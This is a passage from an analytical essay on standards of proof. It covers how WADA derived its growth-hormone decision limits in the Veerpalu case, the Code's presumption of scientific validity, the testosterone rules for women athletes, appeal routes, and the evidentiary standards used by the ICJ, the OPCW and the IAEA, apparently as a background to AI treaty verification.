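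The highest of 48 results will typically be near the 98th percentile, so the sample contains almost no direct information about the 99.99th. If the ratios follow the assumed curve exactly and nobody adds a safety margin, about one in six studies of this size would, by chance, produce a limit so low that at least one in roughly 2,000 clean men would exceed it. That is at least five times the intended rate.

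The limit also depends on the choice of curve. WADA used two in its studies, the lognormal and the gamma, which both describe values that cluster at the lower end with a long tail of high ones. The two curves can be similar in the middle but differ in the tail. If the average ratio is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, one clean athlete in 10,000 will exceed about 2.2 on a gamma curve and about 2.4 on a lognormal curve. Both curves fitted the 2009 data, and WADA chose the lognormal because it gave higher limits.

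WADA then checked the limits against results from routine testing. The first check added 711 men's samples for kit 1 but only 38 for kit 2. Including the usable samples from the original study, kit 2 had only 142 samples when WADA published the limits in June 2010. A later check used 1,297 men's samples for kit 1 and 352 for kit 2. The lognormal curve did not fit the new data well, so WADA switched to the gamma curve. The later check gave limits below the published ones, which WADA took as confirmation that its limits were safe.

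### Why the panel was not satisfied

The arbitrators, Romano Subiotto, Olli Rauste and Massimo Coccia, accepted the test method. A peer-reviewed article had described how the test worked, and the experts persuaded them that exercise and altitude would not change the ratio enough to undermine the test. But they also required FIS to prove to comfortable satisfaction that WADA had set the limits correctly, and FIS failed to do so.

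They doubted that so few samples could support an estimate of the 99.99 per cent point, especially for kit 2. They also could not tell which samples WADA had left out of its studies, or why. In the last study it had removed seven because they were suspicious, came from known users or had arrived in bad condition. The limit will be too high if drug users stay in the reference group, but too low if WADA removes high values merely because they are high. In that second case, the study will seem to confirm the limit however high clean athletes' ratios go.

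The explanation also changed during the case. A WADA scientist had written that the limits came from a lognormal curve, and at the hearing another expert said that the larger set of samples fitted one too. FIS disclosed the switch to the gamma curve only six months after the hearing, when it answered a second round of questions from the panel. The arbitrators did not think anyone had tried to mislead them, but the lognormal curve appeared to them to give significantly higher limits on the new data. FIS also had not shown that independent scientists had reviewed the calculations.

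A correct limit for kit 2 might therefore have been above Veerpalu's reading of 2.00. FIS had little other evidence against him. It claimed that an Estonian official had admitted the doping in text messages, but the panel found no admission in them. The panel also excluded earlier test results that FIS called suspiciously high, because FIS had not supplied the laboratory records. In March 2013 the panel lifted the ban, though it noted "many factors in this case which tend to indicate" that Veerpalu had used the hormone.

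Small errors in a false-positive rate can matter a great deal, even if an acquittal based on them may look like a technicality. FIS told the panel that more than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positive findings. It considered at least eight of them probably correct, because four athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had a medical exemption for it, and three had accepted the finding. Veerpalu's lawyers replied that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban, or give up because they cannot afford to fight.

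At the claimed false-positive rate of one in 10,000, about one of the 12 findings would be false, and a panel that knew only that an athlete had tested positive could be about 92 per cent sure of doping. If all four of the remaining findings were false, the panel could be only 67 per cent sure. If comfortable satisfaction means 80 per cent, as in the earlier examples, the organisation would win in the first case and lose in the second, even though the false-positive rate would be tiny in both. The real figures were probably better for FIS, because an athlete had to exceed the limits on both kits and Veerpalu was well above most of them. Still, the panel had good reason to ask whether the claimed rate was correct.

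### What the new study found

Laboratories stopped reporting positive growth hormone tests after the award. Owen's *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* reported in August 2014 that WADA had cleared testing to restart after more than a year. By then, statisticians at McGill University in Montreal and Descartes University in Paris had analysed 21,943 samples, including 5,092 men's samples for kit 2. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), they excluded data from nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted their punishment, and documented doing so. They kept the results of three men who were appealing, however extreme those results were.

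The men's limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81, but the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87. The panel had been right to distrust the old kit 2 limit, which was too low by the new estimate. Veerpalu's readings were still above the new limits.

| | Kit 1, A sample | Kit 2, A sample | Kit 1, B sample | Kit 2, B sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's limit in 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Men's limit in 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
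| Veerpalu | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 |

Patrik Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, lost his case in February 2014, before the new limits came out. His panel asked the experts to set the limits aside and say whether his readings showed injected hormone. The anti-doping agency's experts said the readings clearly did. His own experts said there was too little data to rule out a false positive. The panel believed the agency's experts, and Sinkewitz received an eight-year ban because it was his second violation.

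That panel treated the limits as instructions to laboratories about what to report, with no legal force to separate doping from innocence. This is sensible up to a point, because a ratio can be high enough to show doping even if nobody has agreed on an exact limit. But the experts still needed to know how high clean athletes' ratios go, and the small samples had left that uncertain. Diathesopoulou, in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka*, points out that on this view a panel could convict an athlete whose ratio was below the limit if the experts were persuasive enough.

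The panel's description of Veerpalu's case as borderline is a less convincing distinction, because two of Sinkewitz's four readings were lower than Veerpalu's. The passage that the Court of Arbitration for Sport later quoted also compares Veerpalu's reading of 2.00 on kit 2 with 1.81, the limit for kit 1. The limit for kit 2 was 1.68, so he was 19 per cent over it rather than about 10.

Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier, had the highest readings on three of the four measurements. Two Finnish tribunals cleared him because of the Veerpalu award, but in November 2014 CAS found that he had doped. The CAS panel was comfortably satisfied with the new limits. It also accepted their use on a sample from 2011, because it regarded them as evidence, which the ban on retroactive rules does not cover. WADA said that the decision "fully answers all the issues" from Veerpalu's case (Associated Press, *WADA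 says HGH test validated by skier's ban*, 2014).

### The Code's presumption

Since 2015, anti-doping organisations have not normally had to prove their limits in each case. Article 3.2.1 of the Code presumes that analytical methods and decision limits are scientifically valid if certain conditions are met. An athlete may argue that WADA did not meet them, or that the limit is wrong anyway. Because the athlete has to rebut a presumption, the standard is the balance of probability.

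The athlete must first notify WADA of the challenge and explain its basis. WADA then has ten days from receiving the notice and the case file to join the case, submit arguments without becoming a party, or provide evidence. If the case is at CAS and WADA asks for a scientific expert, the panel must appoint one.

The conditions for the presumption have become easier to meet. The 2015 text, quoted by Diathesopoulou, required WADA to consult the relevant scientific community and also required peer review. Under the current wording, shown in Play True Japan's comparison of the 2021 and 2027 Codes, either is enough. FIS could not show that anyone had peer-reviewed the calculations in Veerpalu's case, so the 2015 presumption would not have covered his limits. Under the current wording, WADA's approval after consultation would be enough, and Veerpalu would have to prove that the limits were probably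 wrong. His panel did not find that they were, and it accepted that further studies might confirm them.

Other parts of the Code bar athletes from challenging WADA's choices at all. For some substances, WADA tells laboratories not to report estimated amounts below a minimum level, and athletes cannot dispute where it sets that level. Article 4.3.3 also bars them from arguing that a substance on the Prohibited List does not enhance performance or harm health. Under this article, if WADA had listed bromantan by name as a stimulant, the Russians in Atlanta could not have won by arguing that it was not one.

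There is a good case for settling the science once, because how high clean athletes' ratios go is a fact about athletes in general and does not change between hearings. If every panel decided it afresh, two skiers with identical readings could get different results because one had hired a better statistician. Arbitrators are also poorly equipped to do this work. Lallukka's panel said its job was to check that the experts' conclusions followed soundly from the facts, not to redo their analysis. In Veerpalu's case, FIS had to defend calculations that WADA had made, and the results were confusing. Article 3.2.1 at least lets WADA explain its own work.

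The objection is that the athlete has to disprove a limit using data that WADA holds. Diathesopoulou asks whether the rule offers only an "illusion of fairness", since athletes have neither WADA's laboratories nor its money. The rule also lowers the certainty needed for a conviction. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a limit is badly wrong. In 2013 that doubt could have defeated the charge. Under Article 3.2.1 the panel has to treat the limit as valid, because the athlete has not shown that it is probably wrong. The panel may then be comfortably satisfied that there was a violation even though it is not comfortably satisfied that the science is sound.

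Veerpalu's case supports both sides. The re-study was much better evidence than anything an athlete could have commissioned, and repeating it for every skier would be wasteful. But WADA commissioned it only after FIS had lost a case in which it had to prove the limit. If the present presumption had applied in 2011, the old kit 2 limit might well have survived, leaving clean men with ratios between 1.68 and 1.87 at risk. It seems reasonable to presume a limit valid once the data, exclusions and calculations behind it are published for others to check. The current article accepts consultation by the body that set the limit as enough, which is a much weaker safeguard.

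### When the federation has to justify the rule

Doping panels avoid the question of whether a limit is itself justified, but disputes over testosterone in women's athletics raised it. In 2014 Indian officials excluded the sprinter Dutee Chand from competition because her natural testosterone was too high. The international athletics federation, then called the IAAF, barred women with levels above 10 nanomoles per litre unless they lowered them. Its experts put the usual female range at 0.1 to 3.08 nanomoles per litre. Chand challenged the federation's regulations at CAS as discriminatory.

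Both sides agreed that Chand had to prove the regulations invalid, but that once she showed they were discriminatory on their face, the IAAF had to justify them. Lin (2019), in *Problems of Proof for the Ban on Female Athletes*, reports that the panel applied the balance of probabilities. The experts disagreed about whether natural testosterone affects the body in the same way as injected testosterone. The panel could not decide, so Chand lost that point because she had the burden of proving it. But the IAAF failed to show that women with testosterone above 10 nanomoles per litre gained a large enough advantage to justify excluding them. In July 2015 the panel suspended the regulations and gave the IAAF two years to find better evidence.

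In 2018 the IAAF set a new testosterone limit of 5 nanomoles per litre. It applied to women with XY chromosomes and particular differences of sexual development, in certain events including the 400 metres. Caster Semenya, the South African Olympic champion at 800 metres, challenged it and lost in May 2019. A majority of the panel found the rule discriminatory but "necessary, reasonable and proportionate" as a way to protect fair competition.

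Lin argues that the federation should have had to prove its case to comfortable satisfaction. Lin wrote when CAS had published only a press release about Semenya's case, and assumes that the framework from Chand's case applied to it. Lin's reasons are that the rule could end an athlete's international career, as a doping ban can, and that the federation had far more money and better access to the evidence. Lin would also have put the burden on the federation from the start and required the panel to test the quality of the scientific studies more systematically.

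The comparison with doping is strong. In 2013 Veerpalu, whom FIS accused of cheating, could insist that a doubtful scientific limit be proved to comfortable satisfaction. Nobody accused Chand or Semenya of doing anything wrong, yet the IAAF could exclude them on weaker proof. A higher standard would have made no difference to Chand, because the IAAF could not meet even the lower one. It might have helped Semenya, whose panel was divided.

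But comfortable satisfaction was designed for accusations, where a wrongful finding usually does more harm than a missed one. An eligibility rule also affects the other women in the race. If the federation is right about the advantage and a panel strikes the rule down, they lose places and prize money. Someone who thinks striking down a justified rule is as bad as upholding an unjustified one should prefer the balance of probabilities. To defend the higher standard, Lin needs to show that wrongly excluding a few women is worse than wrongly disadvantaging many. That is plausible, because the excluded women may lose their careers or have to take medication they do not need.

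Even then, the standard would settle only part of the dispute. A panel can apply it to the claim that high testosterone improves a runner's time by, say, 2 per cent. Whether 2 per cent is enough to exclude her is a judgement about fairness, which more evidence about hormones may not resolve, so Semenya's arbitrators could have disagreed about the rule even if they had agreed on all the science.

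## Is the standard fair to someone facing a career-ending ban?

If Marta is 27 when a four-year ban begins, she will be 31 when it ends, without recent results or funding, and she may never row for her country again. A sports panel can impose that ban while it still has a reasonable doubt about her guilt, though the same doubt would prevent a criminal court in a common-law country from even fining her for shoplifting.

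### Is a ban a punishment?

One argument for a higher standard of proof is that a ban resembles a criminal penalty because, unlike damages, it doesn't compensate a victim. Dambergs, a vice-president of the international bobsleigh federation writing in a personal capacity, reports this argument in *Standard of Proof in Court of Arbitration for Sport in Antidoping Cases* without fully accepting it. The argument has support from lawyers who defended the first Code. In a 2003 opinion on the Code's compatibility with human rights, Kaufmann-Kohler, Malinverni and Rigozzi wrote that disqualifying an athlete from a race only removes an unfair advantage, whereas a suspension punishes the athlete.

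Jean-Paul Costa, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, advised WADA in 2013 that doping sanctions are not criminal. According to Dambergs, Costa reasoned that they do not lead to prosecution or prison and apply only to athletes and their staff, who have agreed to the rules. A ban is milder than many criminal sentences because it does not involve prison, but criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt even when the only penalty is a fine. Costa's argument therefore depends heavily on the athlete's agreement to the rules.

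Athletes have little freedom to refuse that agreement, because an international rower who rejects the Code cannot compete. In its 2018 judgment on the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished compulsory from voluntary arbitration, as Wolters Kluwer's *How the European Court for Human Rights Interferes in (Sports) Arbitration* explains. In 2025 the same court said that sports bodies can "dictate terms" to athletes. Marta's signature binds her to the Code, but it is poor evidence that the standard is fair.

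Supporters of comfortable satisfaction also point to sports bodies' lack of police powers, as the panel in the Pobeda match-fixing case did, but these bodies have some advantages over the police. Athletes have a duty to cooperate with investigators, and Dambergs reports that CAS, in the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov's case, accepted that anti-doping organisations may use evidence obtained in breach of athletes' human rights. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, the new Code makes the duty to cooperate subject to legal safeguards, including the right to a lawyer and the right not to incriminate oneself. Criminal defendants have similar protections, but the case against them must also be proved to the criminal standard.

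Dambergs makes a better argument about investigative powers. When a state organises the doping and hides the evidence, he says, the criminal standard would make a violation almost impossible to prove. Many guilty athletes would escape, but that has to be weighed against the harm of banning innocent ones. Under the formula for weighing errors, a standard of 95 per cent is right if banning an innocent athlete is 19 times as bad as clearing a guilty one. That ratio seems high for a two-year ban, since a cleared doper may keep medals that belong to other athletes and encourage them to dope. It is more plausible for a lifetime ban on a young athlete.

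In an ordinary case like Marta's, the criminal standard would change little. If both bottles contain the steroid and nobody doubts the laboratory's work, the organisation has probably already proved the steroid's presence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal law also allows some offences that require no proof of intent. Kaufmann-Kohler and her colleagues cite Salabiaku v France, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may, under certain conditions, punish an objective fact whether or not the person meant any harm. They conclude that strict liability for doping would be acceptable even if the criminal presumption of innocence applied.

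Under the criminal standard, Marta would still have to prove that she did not dope intentionally to avoid the four-year ban. Someone worried about athletes who ate contaminated meat should therefore object more to that burden than to the standard for proving the violation. The criminal standard would matter much more in cases without a positive test, such as those based on blood values or a former teammate's testimony, though such cases could still be won, as the sprinter Michelle Collins's case showed.

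### What do other professions require?

The Code's official comparison with professional misconduct cases has never been accurate for English solicitors. Until 2019, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can end a solicitor's career, required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than comfortable satisfaction. It now applies the balance of probabilities, a lower one.

The solicitors' regulator had wanted the tribunal to move to the civil standard of proof for years. In December 2016 the regulator's chief executive said that arguing for the change was like "pushing an open door", but his counterpart at the tribunal dismissed this as "a mere Christmas wishlist", according to Solicitors Journal's *SDT to move to civil standard of proof*. The tribunal later came to support the change and held a three-month consultation, which drew 28 responses. Most respondents did not support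 the change, Mondaq reports, but the tribunal went ahead with it.

The Legal Services Board approved the new standard in July 2019, and the tribunal has applied it to proceedings issued since 25 November 2019. The board's chief executive, Neil Buckley, welcomed the change in New Law Journal's *Solicitors on balance* (2019) because it matched the approach of the rest of the legal services market and "almost all professional regulators". Barristers had moved to the civil standard in April 2019, according to Howden's *Bossing the rules*. New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2019) noted that only the vets' regulator would still use the criminal standard in England and Wales. The Law Society of Scotland's *SSDT announces important change in standard of proof applied to professional misconduct* reports that the Scottish solicitors' tribunal voted for the same change in December 2025.

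These changes help WADA's case. A tribunal can now strike off an English solicitor when it is 60 per cent sure of misconduct, while a doping panel that was equally sure of a violation would have to clear the athlete. If that is fair to the solicitor, it is hard to see why the athlete needs the criminal standard.

Not everyone thinks it is fair. Christina Blacklaws, a former president of the Law Society of England and Wales, called the tribunal's move to the civil standard "disappointing" in the Law Society Gazette. Legal Futures' *SDT to move to civil standard of proof* reports that the tribunal rejected suggestions that the change would lead to "easier prosecutions". If the tribunal meant that cases will be no easier to prove, that is difficult to accept, because a tribunal that is 70 per cent sure can now find a case proved, which it could not do under the old standard. Buckley's argument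 about consistency is also limited, since regulators can all agree on a standard that is too low.

The tribunal's main reason was to protect the public. A dishonest solicitor who keeps practising may steal from clients who cannot know about the earlier accusation. A rower who wrongly escapes a ban harms her rivals, but she is less likely to make a stranger lose their home. If missed violations generally do less damage in sport, the standard of proof should be higher there, and comfortable satisfaction is higher than the civil standard.

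Solicitors also have advantages that Marta lacks. Their regulator has to prove any dishonesty it alleges, and they can appeal to the High Court, which can correct serious errors of fact. Comparing only the standards of proof leaves out much of what makes a disciplinary system fair or unfair.

### How sure is "comfortable"?

One arbitrator may be comfortably satisfied by evidence that leaves another unconvinced. Dambergs complains that the standard is subjective and invites speculation about whether the evidence was sufficient, which damages the authority of CAS awards. He compares Zubkov's case with that of two Russian lugers, Albert Demchenko and Tatiana Ivanova. By his account, their federation's disciplinary commission had the same indirect evidence as the IOC but imposed no sanction. It reasoned that a possible lifetime Olympic ban required an especially high degree of conviction, which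 the evidence did not produce.

The comparison may be a little unfair, because the IOC also had the abnormal salt levels in Zubkov's own samples. Still, WADA itself acknowledges in its implementation guide that panels dealing with contamination have reached "inconsistent or problematic results", mostly at first instance but sometimes at CAS.

An arbitrator's attitude matters more when the standard is vague. Pechstein alleged that the president of her CAS panel had once told a lawyer that he took a "hard line on doping issues". The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected her appeal, and the European Court of Human Rights later rejected her complaint that CAS lacked independence. But even an honest, independent arbitrator may be unusually easy or hard to convince.

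Surveys of judges suggest how large such differences can be. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, asked his colleagues to put percentages on the American standards of proof, and he included ten judges' answers in his decision in United States v Fatico. The judges who gave a figure for "clear and convincing" evidence, the American intermediate standard, put it at 60 to 75 per cent. Their figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed about 170 federal judges, whose average figures were roughly 55 per cent for the balance of probabilities, 75 for the intermediate standard and 90 for the criminal one.

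American judges were interpreting a different phrase, so their answers do not show what CAS arbitrators mean by comfortable satisfaction. But they suggest that experienced lawyers can treat an intermediate standard as distinct from the other two and still disagree by 15 percentage points about what probability it requires.

A gap of that size can decide a case. Suppose three arbitrators all think there is a 75 per cent chance that Marta's coach injected his squad. One requires 65 per cent for comfortable satisfaction, another 70 and the third 85, so they find against him by two to one. If the second arbitrator had required 80 per cent instead, the coach would have won by two to one, even though all three assessed the evidence the same way.

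The criminal standard has the same problem. Weinstein's colleagues differed by 19 points over proof beyond reasonable doubt, slightly more than they did over the intermediate standard. The criminal standard is higher, so using it instead of comfortable satisfaction would protect more innocent athletes, but it would not necessarily make panels more consistent.

Dambergs would amend the Code to require arbitrators to weigh evidence according to logic, science and principles of justice. Arbitrators should already do this, and the requirement would not settle whether 70 per cent is enough. WADA could publish a rough percentage as guidance, which would at least show the arbitrators in the example that they disagree about the rule, but it would not help them estimate the probability. For the estimate itself, athletes depend on written reasons that explain how likely the panel thought each innocent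 explanation was, and why.

### Who can correct a panel's mistake?

CAS can rehear a doping case from the beginning, so an athlete who loses the first hearing can bring better evidence on appeal, as the race walker Koki Ikeda did. But WADA can appeal too, and an athlete who wins the first hearing may lose the second, as the sprinter Erriyon Knighton did. After CAS has decided, either side will find it very difficult to reopen the facts.

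The Swiss Federal Tribunal can set an award aside if CAS lacked jurisdiction, the panel was improperly composed, a party did not get a proper hearing, or the result violates public policy. It does not reweigh the evidence and generally accepts the facts as CAS found them. A panel does not violate public policy merely by misjudging a witness or accepting thin evidence, even if the mistake is obvious. Marta could therefore lose her appeal even if the judges agreed that her panel should not have been comfortably satisfied.

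Athletes have also argued unsuccessfully in the Swiss court that doping charges are criminal. Dambergs reports that when CAS decided Pechstein's case in 2009, it cited several earlier awards that the court had upheld against this argument. The court's reason was that doping cases concern private-law relationships, so the criminal standard does not apply.

An athlete can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court hears complaints against states, so her complaint is against Switzerland for failing to protect her rights. Pechstein brought such a case after the skating federation banned her for two years because of her blood profile. CAS had heard her appeal in private, although she had asked for a public hearing. The parties had questioned twelve experts.

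In *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that denying Pechstein a public hearing had violated her right to a fair trial under Article 6. She had also relied on that article's presumption of innocence, but the court upheld only her complaint about the public hearing and treated her case as a civil and disciplinary matter. CAS said in *ECHR judgment of 2 October 2018 is now final and binding* that the ruling confirmed CAS was a genuine independent tribunal.

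A public hearing can make mistakes easier to detect, though it does not change the standard of proof. Outside scientists can hear what the experts said about an athlete's blood and compare it with what the panel wrote. This is a useful safeguard because the standard depends so much on the arbitrators' judgement, but the Swiss court still does not have to look at the evidence again.

Caster Semenya challenged the testosterone rules, and in July 2025 the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated her right to a fair hearing. *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) says her case required a "particularly rigorous examination" because a sports body had forced her to use the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and the dispute concerned civil rights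 that Swiss law treats as fundamental.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the Swiss court had not examined Semenya's case rigorously enough. CAS had expressed serious concerns about whether athletes could keep their testosterone below the limit, but had left the question open. The Swiss judges had asked only whether CAS's conclusion was "unjustified" on the facts it had found. The Grand Chamber said the question of compliance was decisive for the case, and blamed the inadequate review on the Swiss court's "very restrictive interpretation" of public policy. It did not decide whether the testosterone rules were discriminatory, because it held that those complaints fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction.

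Marta could argue that a four-year ban also deserves rigorous review, because a sports body required her to arbitrate at CAS too, and the Swiss constitution protects the freedom to practise a profession. Switzerland could reply that an ordinary doping case is less serious than Semenya's, where Blackstone Chambers notes that her privacy, bodily integrity and dignity were at stake.

Winning that argument might not help Marta much. The Swiss judges failed Semenya largely by not following up doubts that CAS had expressed. If Marta's panel was confident and wrong, its award might contain no such doubts, and a court that relied on them would review it less strictly than an award from a panel that admitted its uncertainty.

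A wrongful acquittal by CAS is as hard to correct as a wrongful ban, so finality alone does not justify the criminal standard. Finality matters more if an uncorrected ban harms an innocent athlete more than an uncorrected acquittal harms rivals. For an athlete with only a few competitive years left, even a successful appeal may come too late.

### Why did a Russian court reject the Zubkov award?

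The New York Convention, the treaty on foreign arbitration, lets national courts refuse to recognise an award that conflicts with their country's public policy. Zubkov asked the Moscow City Court to refuse recognition after CAS upheld the loss of his two Olympic titles. Interfax's *Moscow City Court restores bobsledder Zubkov's Olympic champion status inside Russia* reports that he no longer received the lifelong stipend Russia pays its Olympic champions, so he had a financial reason to care about his status there.

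The court ruled in Zubkov's favour on 21 November 2018. According to Dambergs, it held that Russian public policy includes the presumption of innocence and that any doubt about guilt must count in the accused's favour. It considered that CAS had found him guilty on assumptions alone. The Russian Olympic Committee, which had joined the IOC in asking the court to end the case, appealed and lost in January 2019.

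The TASS headline *Moscow court recognizes bobsledder Zubkov as not guilty of violating anti-doping rules* overstates the ruling. The court refused to recognise the award in Russia, which is different from retrying the case and finding that he had not doped. Sports bodies outside Russia could still treat him as disqualified, because they can keep their own results without a Moscow court's help.

The court's complaint about assumptions would be serious if CAS had relied only on Zubkov's membership of the Russian team, but CAS also had the salt in his samples as evidence. The rule that any doubt must favour the accused is much broader, and a court that applied it consistently would have to reject many ordinary doping awards as well.

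Dambergs points out that other countries also treat the presumption of innocence as part of their public policy, so the problem could arise outside Russia. But those countries may limit the presumption to criminal cases, and a CAS award would then not violate it. He doubts that rewriting the Code's standard would have changed the result in Moscow.

### What did the advice on the 2027 Code say about proof?

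WADA consulted two human rights experts on the 2027 Code, Snežana Samardžić-Marković and the barrister Michael Beloff, and adopted all their recommendations, according to its implementation guide. The standard of proof stayed the same, as the Sport Integrity Commission's new rules for New Zealand show. If the guide is right, neither expert recommended changing it.

Beloff's opinion is weaker support for comfortable satisfaction than it may seem. WADA says the opinion addressed whether the proposed changes to the 2021 Code were compatible with human rights principles, and nobody proposed changing the standard of proof. Beloff was also one of the three arbitrators who adopted the Atlanta formula in the Chinese swimmers' case in 1998. He knew the standard well, but an athlete who thought it unfair might have wanted an opinion from someone who had not helped adopt it.

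## What standards of proof do international bodies use against states?

A treaty restricting AI would bind states, which are harder to investigate than athletes or clubs. A state controls its own territory, police and archives, so it often holds most of the evidence about what it did, and no international court can send officers to seize it. International bodies use very different standards of proof. The UN's highest court requires "fully conclusive" evidence to hold a state responsible for genocide. Chemical weapons investigators need "reasonable grounds", and the board of the nuclear inspectorate votes without any stated standard. WADA has to meet a lower standard when it accuses a national anti-doping agency than an organisation has to meet when it accuses Marta.

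### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judges developed their standards of proof case by case, starting with Britain's claim against Albania. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, or at least that Albania had known about them and had not warned anyone.

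In its 1949 judgment the ICJ rejected the first allegation. Britain's witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, had relied partly on what others had told him, and the judges said that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required more certainty than his evidence provided.

Britain had no direct evidence for the second allegation either. The judges accepted that a state can hardly collect evidence inside another's territory, so they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts must have noticed anyone laying mines. The court held, by 11 votes to 5, that Albania was responsible for failing to warn the ships. It ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000.

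The ICJ stayed close to the criminal standard of proof but accepted a wider range of evidence to meet it, whereas the panel in the Pobeda match-fixing case treated an investigator's limited powers as a reason to require less certainty. The ICJ's approach helps an accuser who lacks access without making it easier to condemn an innocent state.

### Genocide at Srebrenica

Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) gives two formulas for the proof Bosnia needed. The court had to be "fully convinced", by "fully conclusive" evidence, that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for the acts of those who committed it. The court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for Bosnia's other claims, that Serbia had failed to prevent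 genocide and to punish it.

Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The judges found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings across Bosnia, mostly of Bosnian Muslims, but they found that intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 men in July 1995. Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities proved intent across the whole country. The court replied that, to prove intent, a pattern would have to be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent".

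The ICJ's test is very demanding. Someone could explain much of the violence as an attempt to drive Muslims out of an area, which the court distinguished from an attempt to destroy them. Under comfortable satisfaction, an alternative explanation defeats a charge only if it has a serious chance of being true, as the race walker Koki Ikeda's did. Taken literally, the ICJ's test would let a much less likely alternative defeat a charge of genocide.

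In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice did not hold Serbia responsible for the killings at Srebrenica, although Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support. According to the court's press release, Serbia had nevertheless violated its duties to prevent the genocide there and to cooperate fully with the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges awarded no compensation, but they told Serbia to hand over Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander. Serbia arrested him four years later.

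The second formula closely resembles the Code's. Both require a high degree of certainty, mention the seriousness of the allegation and avoid percentages. But the ICJ ties the level of certainty itself to the seriousness of the charge, a view that the CAS panel rejected in the kayaker Nikolay Lipkin's case. The ICJ applied two levels to the same massacre, a higher one for committing genocide and apparently a lower one for failing to prevent it. Its formula also lacks the Code's upper and lower limits, so two judges could disagree widely about what is "appropriate".

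The lower standard of proof may not be why Bosnia won its claim that Serbia failed to prevent genocide. For that claim, Bosnia had to show that Serbia had influence over the killers, should have known of a serious risk of genocide, and did too little to prevent it. Those facts are much easier to prove than that Serbia directed or controlled the killers, which Bosnia had to show to prove that Serbia had committed genocide.

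Serbia also refused to produce the full text of some documents. The ICJ turned down Bosnia's requests for them, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. If the missing text showed who gave the orders, Serbia gained by withholding it, because every gap counts against the accuser when evidence must be "fully conclusive". In 1949 the court had done more to help a state that could not see its opponent's files.

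### Reasonable grounds to blame an air force

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 2018 its member states told its staff to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team set up to do this applies a standard of "reasonable grounds", which it describes as having "a sufficient and reliable body of information". According to the OPCW (2026), international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard.

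In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 named people and affected dozens more. The investigators reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They found nothing concrete to support the other explanations offered by the government of Bashar al-Assad. After Assad fled in December 2024, Syria's new authorities gave the team full access to the country for the first time.

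The team establishes facts, such as who dropped a cylinder, but cannot declare that Syria broke the treaty. It leaves the legal consequences to member states and courts, and tries to keep its evidence in a form they can use, with records of who has handled each item.

Its reports have still had consequences. In April 2021, a year after the first report blamed Syria's air force for three attacks, OPCW member states suspended Syria's right to vote. Less happened after the third report, on an attack in Douma that killed 43 civilians. The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023) notes that Russia had previously blocked attempts in the UN Security Council to order an International Criminal Court investigation.

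When the Douma report came out, the OPCW's director-general announced that "the world now knows the facts" (OPCW, 2023). "Knows" is much stronger than the report's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". The investigators may well have been sure enough to justify saying "knows", but the standard is only a minimum, so a reader cannot tell whether they were 60 or 95 per cent sure. A court that needs more certainty has to weigh the evidence again. Investigators could make that easier by also stating how confident they are.

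### A finding by vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors gather the evidence, but a board of 35 countries votes on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, which allows the agency to inspect. Article XII.C of the agency's statute provides for findings of non-compliance but does not set a standard of proof.

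The IAEA's board first found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. The sanctions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes.

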